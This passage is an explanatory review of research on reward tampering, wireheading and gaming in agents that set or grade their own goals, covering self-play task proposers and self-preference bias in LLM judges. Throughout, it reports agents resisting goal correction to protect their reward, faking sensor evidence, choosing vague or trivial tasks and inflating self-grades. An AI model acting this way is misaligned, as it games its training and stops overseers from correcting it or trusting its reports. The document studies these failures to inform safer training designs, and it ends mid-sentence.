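Everitt and colleagues mention one exception to their claim that an agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward function. If the function already gives the maximum reward in every state, tampering cannot increase the agent's reward.

An agent that sets itself a trivial goal has nothing to gain from reward tampering. The ScienceWorld agent, for example, could choose the goal "the agent", which every room description satisfies. While it held that goal, it would earn the maximum reward of 1 whatever it did, so it could not earn more by rewriting its code or faking its observations. A developer who found no tampering in such an agent would therefore have learned little about how it would behave with a harder goal.

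The exception covers raising the reward, but the agent may also have a reason to protect it. An agent that plans ahead expects to lose reward if the developers replace its trivial goal with a hard one. In the chess example from Everitt, Filan and colleagues, the program sets its utility to a constant 1 and then only needs to stop anyone from changing it back. They warn that, in the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving and is hard to stop. Ring and Orseau reach a similar result for a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box and code that the world can alter. Under certain conditions, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

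A goal that happens to be met now does not fully satisfy the exception. If a robot's goal is "mug in the sink" and the mug is already there, someone might still take it out, so the robot has a reason to guard the mug or to feed its reward function an old picture of the sink.

### Judging the future by the present goal

The first remedy that Everitt and colleagues analyse for reward-function tampering is current-RF optimization. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary agent tries to maximise

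R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …,

where S is the state at each step and Θ is the reward function in force at that step. It can raise this total by changing the later functions. A current-RF agent at step 1 instead scores every future state with the function it has now:

R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

Changing Θ₂ no longer directly improves the score. Changing Θ₁ would, but the agent cannot do so because Θ₁ is already set when it acts.

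How a current-RF agent behaves also depends on how it predicts its later actions. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent starts with the faulty function that rewards rocks. If it foresees that a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps collecting them. This breaks the condition about not walking around the user, even though the agent leaves the θ squares alone. An agent that instead plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions sees no advantage in avoiding correction. It passes the user, receives the right settings and collects diamonds.

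For a self-set goal, the result depends on whether the agent has already adopted a goal when it makes the choice. Suppose a mug is on a table, and a robot can choose between two goals: "mug on the shelf", which it achieves on 20 percent of attempts, and "mug on the table", which is already true.

If the robot has already adopted the shelf goal, it uses that goal to judge whether to switch. Keeping the goal gives a 0.2 chance of getting the mug onto the shelf. Switching gives no chance, because the robot would then leave the mug where it is. A current-RF robot that foresees this keeps the shelf goal.

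Now suppose the robot starts the round with no goal and earns 1 for achieving whichever goal it names. It has no earlier goal with which to compare the two. The remedy relies on a reward function being in force before the robot chooses, but here the reward function comes into force only as a result of the choice.

A current-RF robot would still choose the table goal, even if we count "earn 1 for meeting whatever goal I name" as its current reward function. That rule is in place before the robot acts, and under it the shelf goal is worth 0.2 and the table goal is worth 1. Applying the remedy correctly doesn't help, because the rule was faulty from the start.

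An autotelic agent that draws a new goal every episode faces this choice each time. Keeping one goal across episodes would help, provided the first goal was good.

The protection is also weaker for agents that do not foresee how a new goal would change their behaviour. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent to changes in its own goals. It would have no reason to drop the shelf goal, and no reason to keep it if switching took no effort. This indifference is a danger in their 2016 paper because the agent may damage itself by accident, but a similar indifference is useful in the later work on tampering because it lets the user correct the agent.

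The remedy also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might otherwise change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Self-set goals are often public. If a maintainer reads a coding agent's stated goal before deciding how much computer time to give it, the agent may have a reason to state an impressive goal regardless of what it expects to achieve.

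*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes current-RF optimization as a method for agents that simulate the likely results of different policies and score those results with the current reward function. Simple methods such as REINFORCE instead strengthen whatever preceded a high reward, so if the reward is the model's own grade, a sensible goal in the prompt does not by itself protect the training from gaming.

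A robot that judges the future by an unchanged goal can still feed itself false evidence that it has met that goal. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's safeguards would not keep it from using the delusion box. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world, an idea from *Model-based Utility Functions*. A robot that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can still believe that the goal area is empty, and would then earn no reward.

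For self-grading, this would mean rewarding a model according to what it believes about its answer and ignoring the grade it writes. The developer would need a reliable way to read those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent may find belief states that the reward function misreads. Majha and colleagues describe a cleaning agent that changes its stored beliefs to whatever earns the most reward.

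### Learning a criterion the agent cannot shift

The second remedy for reward-function tampering lets the agent learn what the user wants but prevents its actions from changing the answer. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process uninfluenceable. The note in the envelope, written an hour ago, was a simple example.

Preventing the agent from shifting the average result is not enough. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a coin toss that decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black. The agent normally earns its reward by winning, but before the toss it can reverse the rule so that losing earns the reward. Either way, its reward function has an even chance of favouring white, so the average stays the same. The agent will still reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

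Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In one, the agent treats the user's intended reward function as an unknown fact and uses the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to them as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects them. In the other, the agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent can predict that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

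Armstrong and colleagues tested the second method in their simulation of a child who asks its parents about a career. In one version, each parent was equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It scored an average of 5.2 by its own count but only 2.45 by the mother's answer. The agent that used the second method walked further to ask the mother and scored 5.0.

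An agent that sets its own goals could use the same approach by choosing its own tasks but scoring them with a reward function learned from the user, so that it no longer decided which tasks were worthwhile. It would then earn nothing for choosing a task that somebody had already finished, even if it accurately reported the task as complete.

This requires designers to decide a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the agent can almost certainly steer that process. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with a strong reason to learn what the user wants may use unacceptable means to find out, such as forceful interrogation.

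### Whether self-grading is wireheading

Everitt, Filan and colleagues use "wireheading" only for subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment. In their terms, the chess program that sets its utility to 1 is modifying itself, not wireheading. By the same reasoning, an agent that adopts an easy goal is not wireheading either, though one that gives itself a false grade arguably is.

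Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the word in the same sense, but in one of their examples the faked evidence also changes the agent's goal. A chess agent is unsure what its designers want. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the true goal, which values a loss at −1, and 1/3 to another goal, which values a loss at +1. Both goals value a neutral position at 0. On these probabilities a loss is worth

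(2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3,

so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But it can also lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second goal gives a reward of 1 for a loss, so the agent becomes certain that this goal is correct and values the loss at 1. Everitt and Hutter call this indirect wireheading, because the agent fakes evidence in order to end up with an easier goal.

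One proposed solution to reward tampering forbids actions that make the agent's two predictions of its reward disagree. If the agent sets the sensor itself, it is certain it will see a 1, but its beliefs about the goal give a 1 only a one-in-three chance, so the action is forbidden. An agent allowed to choose its goal could switch to an easier one without faking a signal, so this check would find no disagreement.

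Majha and colleagues define wireheading more broadly, by its causal path. An agent wireheads when its actions influence something other than the state of the world, such as its own reward function. They contrast this with specification gaming and suggest that the two together cover every kind of misalignment. In their simulations, a special square gave the agent this kind of influence, for example by setting its reward to about 10¹⁶. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the square.

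Because a goal is not part of the outside world, this definition, read literally, covers any agent that sets its own goals, even one that chooses hard and useful ones. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may also include agents that helpfully correct a designer's mistake. The causal path alone therefore does not show whether an agent's influence on its goal is harmful.

Using the word "tampering" broadly draws attention to an incentive that these cases share. A developer who looked only for altered code or faked sensors could miss a self-grading model that gives itself full marks for everything. Using the word narrowly makes it clearer what an investigator should look for. An independent measurement of the work can expose a false grade. If the agent really has met an easy goal, the grade is accurate, so the investigator has to ask whether the task was worth doing.

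## Gaming through the choice of task

An agent can choose a bad task even if every verdict on its work is honest. It might choose a trivial task, which takes little or no work, for example because the goal is already met. It might choose a vague task, such as "make this code cleaner", where two careful people could disagree about whether the same result succeeded. Or it might choose an ill-posed task, which looks precise but has no single right answer. For example, "What does this program print?" is ill-posed if the program prints the time of day.

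Each kind of bad task causes a different problem for an outside examiner. The examiner would correctly pass the agent on a trivial task, but would have to notice separately that the task was worthless. On a vague task, the examiner would first have to decide what counts as cleaner code. With the program that prints the time, the examiner could compare the agent's answer exactly with a recorded output and still learn nothing about the agent's skill, because even an agent that understood the program perfectly would have to guess what time the examiner ran it.

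### Why vague tasks pay

Suppose an agent judges its own work and tries to be accurate, but makes mistakes. It passes 95 percent of its real successes. How often it passes a failure depends on how clear the criterion is. If p is the chance of real success and f is the chance of passing a failure, the agent reports a pass with probability

0.95p + f(1 − p).

The agent can choose between two tasks on the online shop's search page. One is to stop the page from listing the same product twice. The agent really succeeds at this 60 percent of the time, and it rarely mistakes a failure for a success, because duplicates are easy to see. The other is to make the page "more intuitive". The agent really succeeds at this only 10 percent of the time, but it grades 90 percent of its failures as successes, because almost any change can look like an improvement.

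| | Real success | False passes among failures | Calculation | Reported passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precise task** | 60% | 2% | (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.02) | 57.8% |
| **Vague task** | 10% | 90% | (0.1 × 0.95) + (0.9 × 0.9) | 90.5% |

If each pass earns the same reward, the vague task earns more than 1.5 times as much as the precise one, although the agent succeeds at it one-sixth as often. About 99 percent of passes on the precise task are real successes, compared with about 10 percent on the vague one. Training can therefore push the agent towards vague tasks even if the agent never intends to game its reward.

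Vagueness also weakens the incentive to improve. If the agent raises its real success rate on the precise task by 10 percentage points, its pass rate rises by 9.3 points. The same improvement on the vague task adds only half a point, because the agent was already grading most of its failed attempts as passes.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. With the other numbers unchanged, the vague task earns more only if the agent passes more than about 54 percent of its failed attempts at that task. If an outside judge passed just 2 percent of failed attempts at either task, the vague task's pass rate would fall to 11.3 percent and the precise task would earn more. But an outside judge whose only criterion is "more intuitive" may be as easy to satisfy as the agent, so someone also has to make the criterion clearer.

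### Choosing goals by learning progress

Many autotelic agents favour moderately difficult goals over those they are most likely to achieve. Colas and colleagues describe GOALGAN, which measures how often the agent reaches each goal and generates new goals that it reaches neither almost always nor almost never. This rules out trivial goals, but it can still select goals that depend on chance. If a robot's goal is for a tossed coin to land heads, it will succeed half the time forever, so the goal will keep looking moderately difficult even though the robot has nothing to learn from it.

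Rules that favour novelty have a similar weakness. *GRIMGEP* (2020) reports that agents which try to make their goals as varied as possible tend to drift towards noise and other parts of the environment they cannot control. A television showing static would give such an agent a new picture to aim for at every moment.

The usual remedy is to choose goals by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on each goal. In principle, the coin toss then scores zero, because the robot's success rate stays at one half. Most of these systems use the absolute size of the change, so the agent also favours goals on which its performance has dropped. Colas and colleagues explain that this lets an agent return to goals it has begun to forget.

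But an agent has to estimate its progress from a limited number of attempts, so chance affects the estimate. If the robot compares its last ten coin tosses with the ten before, the two success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average, which looks like substantial progress. With a thousand tosses in each group, the average difference falls below 0.02. An agent with short records can therefore still make the mistake that learning progress was meant to prevent.

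Measuring progress by the absolute change in success rate creates another way to game the rule. An agent whose success rate kept swinging between 30 and 70 percent would appear to be making rapid progress, even if it ended no better than it began. Real progress may also be useless to the designer. For example, a household robot could spend years learning to stack mugs into taller towers. The rule steers the agent away from tasks that teach it nothing, but someone else has to decide which skills are worth having.

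### Paying for tasks of intermediate difficulty

Some researchers train language models by self-play, in which a proposer invents tasks and a solver attempts them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model in both roles without any tasks written by people. The solver might have to predict a short program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers by running the programs.

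The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, s, over several attempts at the same task:

- 0 if s is 0 or 1;
- 1 − s otherwise.

A task that the solver always or never completes therefore earns the proposer nothing. The method raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4.

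Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but their formula favours fairly hard ones. With eight attempts, a task that the solver completes once earns 0.875, while one that it completes four times earns 0.5. The proposer cannot aim exactly for one success in eight, because the solver might fail every time and leave it with nothing. If a task's true success rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

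(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The first term is the average failure rate, and the second removes the cases in which every attempt fails. For n = 8, the best value of p is about 0.26, which gives an average reward of 0.65.

This moves the exploit from easy tasks to any task that the solver completes about a quarter of the time, whatever the reason. For example, a program might scramble a long input in a complicated but fixed way and print one of four numbers. A solver that cannot follow the calculation will guess correctly a quarter of the time, which gives the proposer almost the maximum reward. The interpreter will grade every guess accurately, but the solver may learn nothing from guessing.

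Zhao and colleagues saw a milder shortcut when they asked the model to build new programs out of its earlier ones. It often wrote a program that simply returned the earlier program's result, which added no difficulty. Some other programs contained variables that revealed the answer. The researchers tried removing these variables, but performance fell, so they left them in. They suggest that the solver may benefit from reasoning its way to an answer even when the task gives it away.

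Other systems reward the proposer most for tasks that the solver gets right half the time. Chae, Alam and Rastogi tried this in Absolute Zero, and final accuracy fell by 2 percent (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025). *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes R-Zero, a system that uses the solver's most common answer in place of a known correct one. Its proposer earns the most when half of the solver's answers match it. A confusing question that splits the solver evenly between two wrong answers would therefore earn the maximum reward.

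Changing the shape of the reward may not be enough to prevent gaming. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), the proposer plants bugs in software and the solver repairs them. The paper's theoretical analysis found that the proposer has several dominant strategies (strategies that serve it best whatever the solver does) that can stop the solver's progress.

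### Hard problems that teach little

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies had and found that the proposer's tasks got worse. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. For each target that the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but simpler theorem for the solver to practise on.

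The solver made eight attempts at each theorem. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward was based on 1 − s, and the proposer earned nothing if every attempt failed. It also earned nothing for theorems among the easiest 30 percent of the batch.

With this reward alone, the proposer eventually began writing theorems with long conclusions that joined many alternatives with "or". More than 80 percent of its theorems came to have such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. The solver could prove many of these theorems, which gave it more training material, but it then proved fewer targets than it did when a repair kept the theorems simpler. Lean had checked every proof correctly, so a better check on the answers would not have helped.

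The researchers fixed this by adding a third role, the Guide, another copy of the starting model that scored each practice theorem for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its statement. They multiplied the Guide's score by the difficulty reward, so a messy theorem earned little even if it was suitably hard. The proposer's theorems then stayed close to the targets in length and form.

Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of targets it would eventually prove. The estimate was 67.1 percent with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. The 1.6-point gap is only a little larger than the 1.1 points by which the estimates varied when the researchers left out some of the data. The run with the Guide was also ahead throughout training, which is stronger evidence that the Guide helped.

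When the researchers removed the Guide and also stopped showing the proposer the unproved targets, self-play did no better than ordinary training on the targets. Tying each practice theorem to a target therefore seems to have mattered more than the Guide. When they instead stopped training the proposer, it could not drift, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it produced. This version proved fewer targets than the one whose proposer drifted, so a proposer that games its reward can still be more useful than one that never adapts.

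The Guide also relied on human judgment. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions by repeatedly reading the proposer's theorems, finding flaws, and telling the Guide to score theorems with those flaws lower. They did not train the Guide during self-play, and they expect it would need to learn which practice theorems are useful if the targets were much harder.

### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

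A more direct approach is to reward the proposer for tasks that improve the solver. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates this improvement without training the solver on each task. Training on a task adjusts the numbers inside a model in a direction that depends on a quantity called the gradient. CompassPlay calculates the gradient for the proposed task and for a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The solver must still succeed on some attempts at the task and fail on others.

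In the coding experiments, the reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Across three runs, accuracy averaged 58.4 percent on coding tests and 50.4 percent on mathematics tests, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 percent under the Absolute Zero reward. The mathematics gain is about the size of the variation between runs. A single run that trained the model only as a solver scored 55.0 percent on coding and 48.0 percent on mathematics, so rewarding the proposer for difficulty had helped with coding but not with mathematics.

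The experiments in Lean exposed a new exploit. Here the proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that theorem's proof. The proposer learned to copy the theorem and change the names. A renamed theorem has almost the same proof, so its gradient points in almost the same direction and earns a high reward. After 75 rounds, 96 percent of the eligible theorems were close copies, compared with fewer than 1 percent under the difficulty reward.

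The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J measures the overlap between the words and symbols of the two theorems. An exact copy has J = 1 and earns nothing. In an audit after about 40 rounds, pure renamings made up 77.5 percent of the theorems without the novelty factor and 1.0 percent with it.

The combined reward also reached the difficulty reward's final total of proved targets with 40 percent fewer hours of computing. The final totals were close, at 2,031 and 2,010 out of 3,323. A reward for novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward, so comparing gradients did help. Each of these Lean results comes from a single run.

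The proposer could earn reward by copying because it could see the theorem its reward was based on. Hiding the reference, as in the coding experiments, removes that shortcut. A proposer might still find other tasks whose gradients point the right way but teach the solver little, since the comparison only approximates the effect of a small training step.

In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores a simulated environment, announces a task, completes it, and saves the final state as the criterion for the solver. Requiring the proposer to complete the task first rules out impossible tasks. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and computer apps, an agent trained this way completed 45.8 percent of the test tasks, compared with 29.5 percent for an agent trained with a proposer that only described tasks.

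The proposer also received a bonus for every subtask it declared, which could encourage it to add unnecessary ones. Liu and colleagues rejected tasks with redundant subtasks and traced which of the proposer's steps had contributed to the final result. The share of useful steps was higher than in a version without subtasks, so the proposer was not simply adding filler. With subtasks included, the agent completed 59.7 percent of the AppWorld tests, close to the 62.7 percent achieved by training on tasks written by people.

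### Checking tasks before training on them

All these repairs change the proposer's reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that which tasks are allowed into training matters more. They compared the two approaches in a system modelled on Absolute Zero, using a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it wrote a Python function and an input. As solver, it predicted what the function would print.

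The researchers varied three parts of the system:

- The solver's reward was either grounded or based on self-consistency. A grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise. A self-consistency reward is the share of the solver's sixteen answers that agree with the one in question. If twelve answers are "7" and four are "9", each "7" earns 0.75 and each "9" earns 0.25, whatever the program really prints.
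- The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts. The researchers measured success against either the program's real output or the output that the proposer claimed it would have.
- A gate either admitted only programs that ran without error and gave the same output twice, or was switched off. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format could enter training.

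Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with fifteen operations, in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. Python programs can print a set's items in a different order on each run, or display decimals inconsistently. Neither can happen in the tiny language, so comparing the two sets of results shows which failures depend on ambiguous outputs.

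The table gives each model's accuracy on test problems after training. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python problems and 0.53 on those in the tiny language.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Tiny language, gate on | Tiny language, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real output** | Real output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
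| **Real output** | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| **Proposer's claim** | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| **Proposer's claim** | Real output | Not run | 0.006 | Not run | 0.58 |

On Python, every run with the gate improved greatly, and even a solver that received no information about correct answers reached 0.67. Every run without the gate ended near zero, including when the solver's answers were checked against real outputs.

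The runs without a gate failed in two ways. When the solver was rewarded for self-consistency, it learned to give the same answer every time, because sixteen identical answers each earn the maximum reward of 1 even if they are wrong. On Python, agreement was almost complete and accuracy was almost zero within about 200 training steps. The same kind of failure occurred in the tiny language, so ambiguous outputs cannot be its only cause.

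When the solver's reward used real outputs, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed or other side effects. The reference answer was then only one of several possible outputs, so the solver matched it partly by luck. In the tiny language, where outputs cannot vary in this way, the corresponding runs stayed near their starting accuracy.

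Pu and colleagues found that, under self-consistency, ambiguous tasks earned more reward than clear ones once the solver had settled into false agreement. Training therefore reinforced the solver's behaviour most strongly on the tasks from which it could learn least.

Pu and colleagues also found that a better-informed proposer could speed up collapse. With the gate off and the solver rewarded for self-consistency, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. They suggest that the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers could agree sooner. This seems to conflict with their finding that ambiguous tasks are the easiest to agree on. The effect is also more on speed than on the final result. In the tiny language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended with higher accuracy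 (0.38 compared with 0.18).

To see how strict the gate had to be, the researchers let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. These runs used Python, a self-consistency reward and a proposer that relied on its own claims.

- At a leak rate of 5 percent, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training jumped from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on similar test problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668.
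- At 20 percent, test accuracy was still 0.651.
- At 40 percent, it was 0.004. A broader average that included other kinds of problem was still slightly above its starting value, so it hid the collapse.
- At 70 percent, the broader average also fell below its starting value.

A developer would therefore have missed the early warning by watching only test scores, or the collapse by watching only the broad average.

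Starting with a strict gate and relaxing it later did not help. After 150 steps with no leak, the researchers introduced a 5 percent leak, and by step 450 accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under the strict gate. The same leak had barely reduced test accuracy when it was present from the start, so some of this difference may be chance variation between runs.

These results strongly support checking tasks as well as answers, at least where a task can be ambiguous, but the proposer's reward may also matter. Pu and colleagues gave the proposer the full reward of 1 for a task that the solver always failed, so unpredictable programs earned especially high rewards in their experiment. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such tasks and checks that programs give the same output twice. Absolute Zero's reward might have slowed the collapse, though it would still give 0.5 for a program whose output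 the solver matched half the time by luck.

The study also used one small model and two closely related kinds of task. Even with the strict gate, learning eventually stalled, and late in training fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks entered the training data. Loosening the gate to leak rates of up to 20 percent left that share about the same. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the difficulty of finding tasks that suited the solver, and recommend remedies that keep the gate strict, such as adding some tasks from outside.

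Running a program twice is also a limited test. A program that behaves differently on one run in a hundred will pass about 98 percent of the time. A program that simply returns its input will always pass, because a trivial task can still be well-posed. The test can't be used on a vague task such as "make this code cleaner", which has no output to compare. The nearest equivalent would be to have two people apply the criterion separately to the same work and to reject the task if they disagreed.

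## Gaming and bias in judging one's own work

Suppose the maintainer of the online shop assigns the task, which is to stop the search page from listing the same product twice, but lets the coding agent decide whether it has succeeded. The agent can no longer choose an easy task, but it can still report a pass while the page goes on listing duplicates. A false pass like this can have three causes:

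- Honest error: the agent misjudges the work, and would misjudge the same work if someone else had done it.
- Standing bias: the agent judges its own work more generously than equally bad work by others, even when a pass earns it nothing.
- Learned inflation: training has rewarded passes, so the agent has learned to produce them.

Researchers can't tell from a single false pass what caused it, so they have to compare many verdicts. To find a standing bias, they compare how often a model passes its own failed work with how often it passes other models' failed work. To find learned inflation, they compare models trained with and without a reward for the verdict.

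| | Does the agent pass other people's failures as readily? | Does it happen before training rewards the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest error** | Yes | Yes |
| **Standing bias** | No | Yes |
| **Learned inflation** | Sometimes | No |

### Honest error

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult repairs to real software. In a separate session, a second copy of the same model read the task and the finished code change and estimated the chance that the change worked. This reviewer could explore the code but not run the tests. The researchers did not train the reviewers, so a high estimate earned no reward.

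| | Patches that worked | Reviewer's average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2-Codex** | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well ratings separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every success outranks every failure, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Uniformly generous ratings don't affect AUROC, because adding ten points to every rating leaves their order unchanged.

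The reviewers were therefore far too optimistic overall and could barely tell a working patch from a broken one.

A preference for their own work does not explain this. On 25 of the tasks, the GPT reviewer gave GPT's patches an average of 74 percent and Gemini's 51 percent, while the Gemini reviewer gave GPT's patches 91 percent and its own 72 percent. Both reviewers overestimated both sets.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones, so the instruction made it little better at telling them apart. Claude's fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on broken ones, which helped separate them, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

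### Preference for one's own work

A model that often votes for its own wrong answers may favor its own work, or it may simply be bad at judging hard questions. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

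On a reading-comprehension test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.3 percent, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments and found that this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference. Some bias remained, and most of the models they tested were older or smaller.

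Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found a much larger effect in one model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, they had twelve models predict whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the predictions with the real results. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own failing code as for failing code by unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was about 1.8, and for a few models it was close to or below 1.

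GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so a judge can have a large ratio and still give few false passes. A judge that wrongly passes 1 percent of other models' failures and 20 percent of its own has a ratio of 20.

Better programmers may also make subtler mistakes. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve models judged them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 and 15 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, though it fell to zero in the easiest.

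This control does not fully separate bias from ordinary error. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it will probably misread it again when it judges that program, while the other eleven judges may easily spot the mistake. GPT-5 would then pass its own failures more often, but not because they are its own. Roytburg and colleagues' method has a similar problem, because two answers can both be wrong without being equally convincing to the judge.

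*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using a task with no right answers. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked 20 sentences from the same list of 200 to use as ingredients for a story. The models then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

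Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average score of 4.88 and all others 3.79, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that barely distinguished between the selections. On each quality rated, such as originality, at least 81 percent of those two judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

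Self-preference may therefore depend on a model's own wording or mistakes, neither of which this task contained. In medical question answering, where models write full answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names would not have prevented it.

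### When the model has just done the work

A model can also judge the same piece of work differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied this with patches that GPT-5 had written for real software problems. GPT-5 rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the software's own tests showed whether it worked. There were three arrangements:

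- In a fresh context, a user presented the patch in a new conversation. The AUROC was 0.99.
- In the same turn, GPT-5 wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. The AUROC was 0.89.
- In a later turn, GPT-5's patch appeared as its earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. The AUROC was 0.92.

If a maintainer picked one working patch and one broken patch at random, the ratings would put them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in the fresh context and 11 times in 100 in the same turn. This happened because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones, which made the two groups overlap more. An equal rise in every rating would not have changed the order.

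This is a standing bias, since GPT-5 gained nothing from a high rating. It differs from the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues measured, because the patch and its author stay the same and only the conversation changes.

Simply telling a model who wrote the work had much less effect. Khullar and colleagues used a related set of patches containing security flaws and told each model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A model's average risk ratings across the three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

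Chae and colleagues report that labels alone shift scores. When they described a selection of story ingredients as "your own selection" instead of another model's, its scores rose by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7, whoever had made it. This result differs less from the previous one than it first appears to, because the increase is only 5 to 10 percent of the scale's range, and half a point on a ten-point scale is about 5 percent. Story ingredients are also a matter of taste, which leaves more room for a label to influence the score.

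Labels may matter even less for some recent models. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts described as Claude's by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. *The Quiet Bundling* found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate code from their own companies more favourably. Neither result rules out bias when a model has just written the code in the same conversation.

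### Grades that rise because they pay

In all these experiments, a generous verdict earned the model nothing. Africa and Ting tested what happens when it does. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks:

- deciding whether a film review was positive or negative;
- single-digit arithmetic;
- summarising a news article in one sentence.

They trained each model with REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples. The runs differed in where the reward came from:

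- In the external condition, the reward was an outside measure of the answer, and the model gave no grade.
- In the ignored-grade condition, the model answered and then graded itself, but the reward was still the outside measure.
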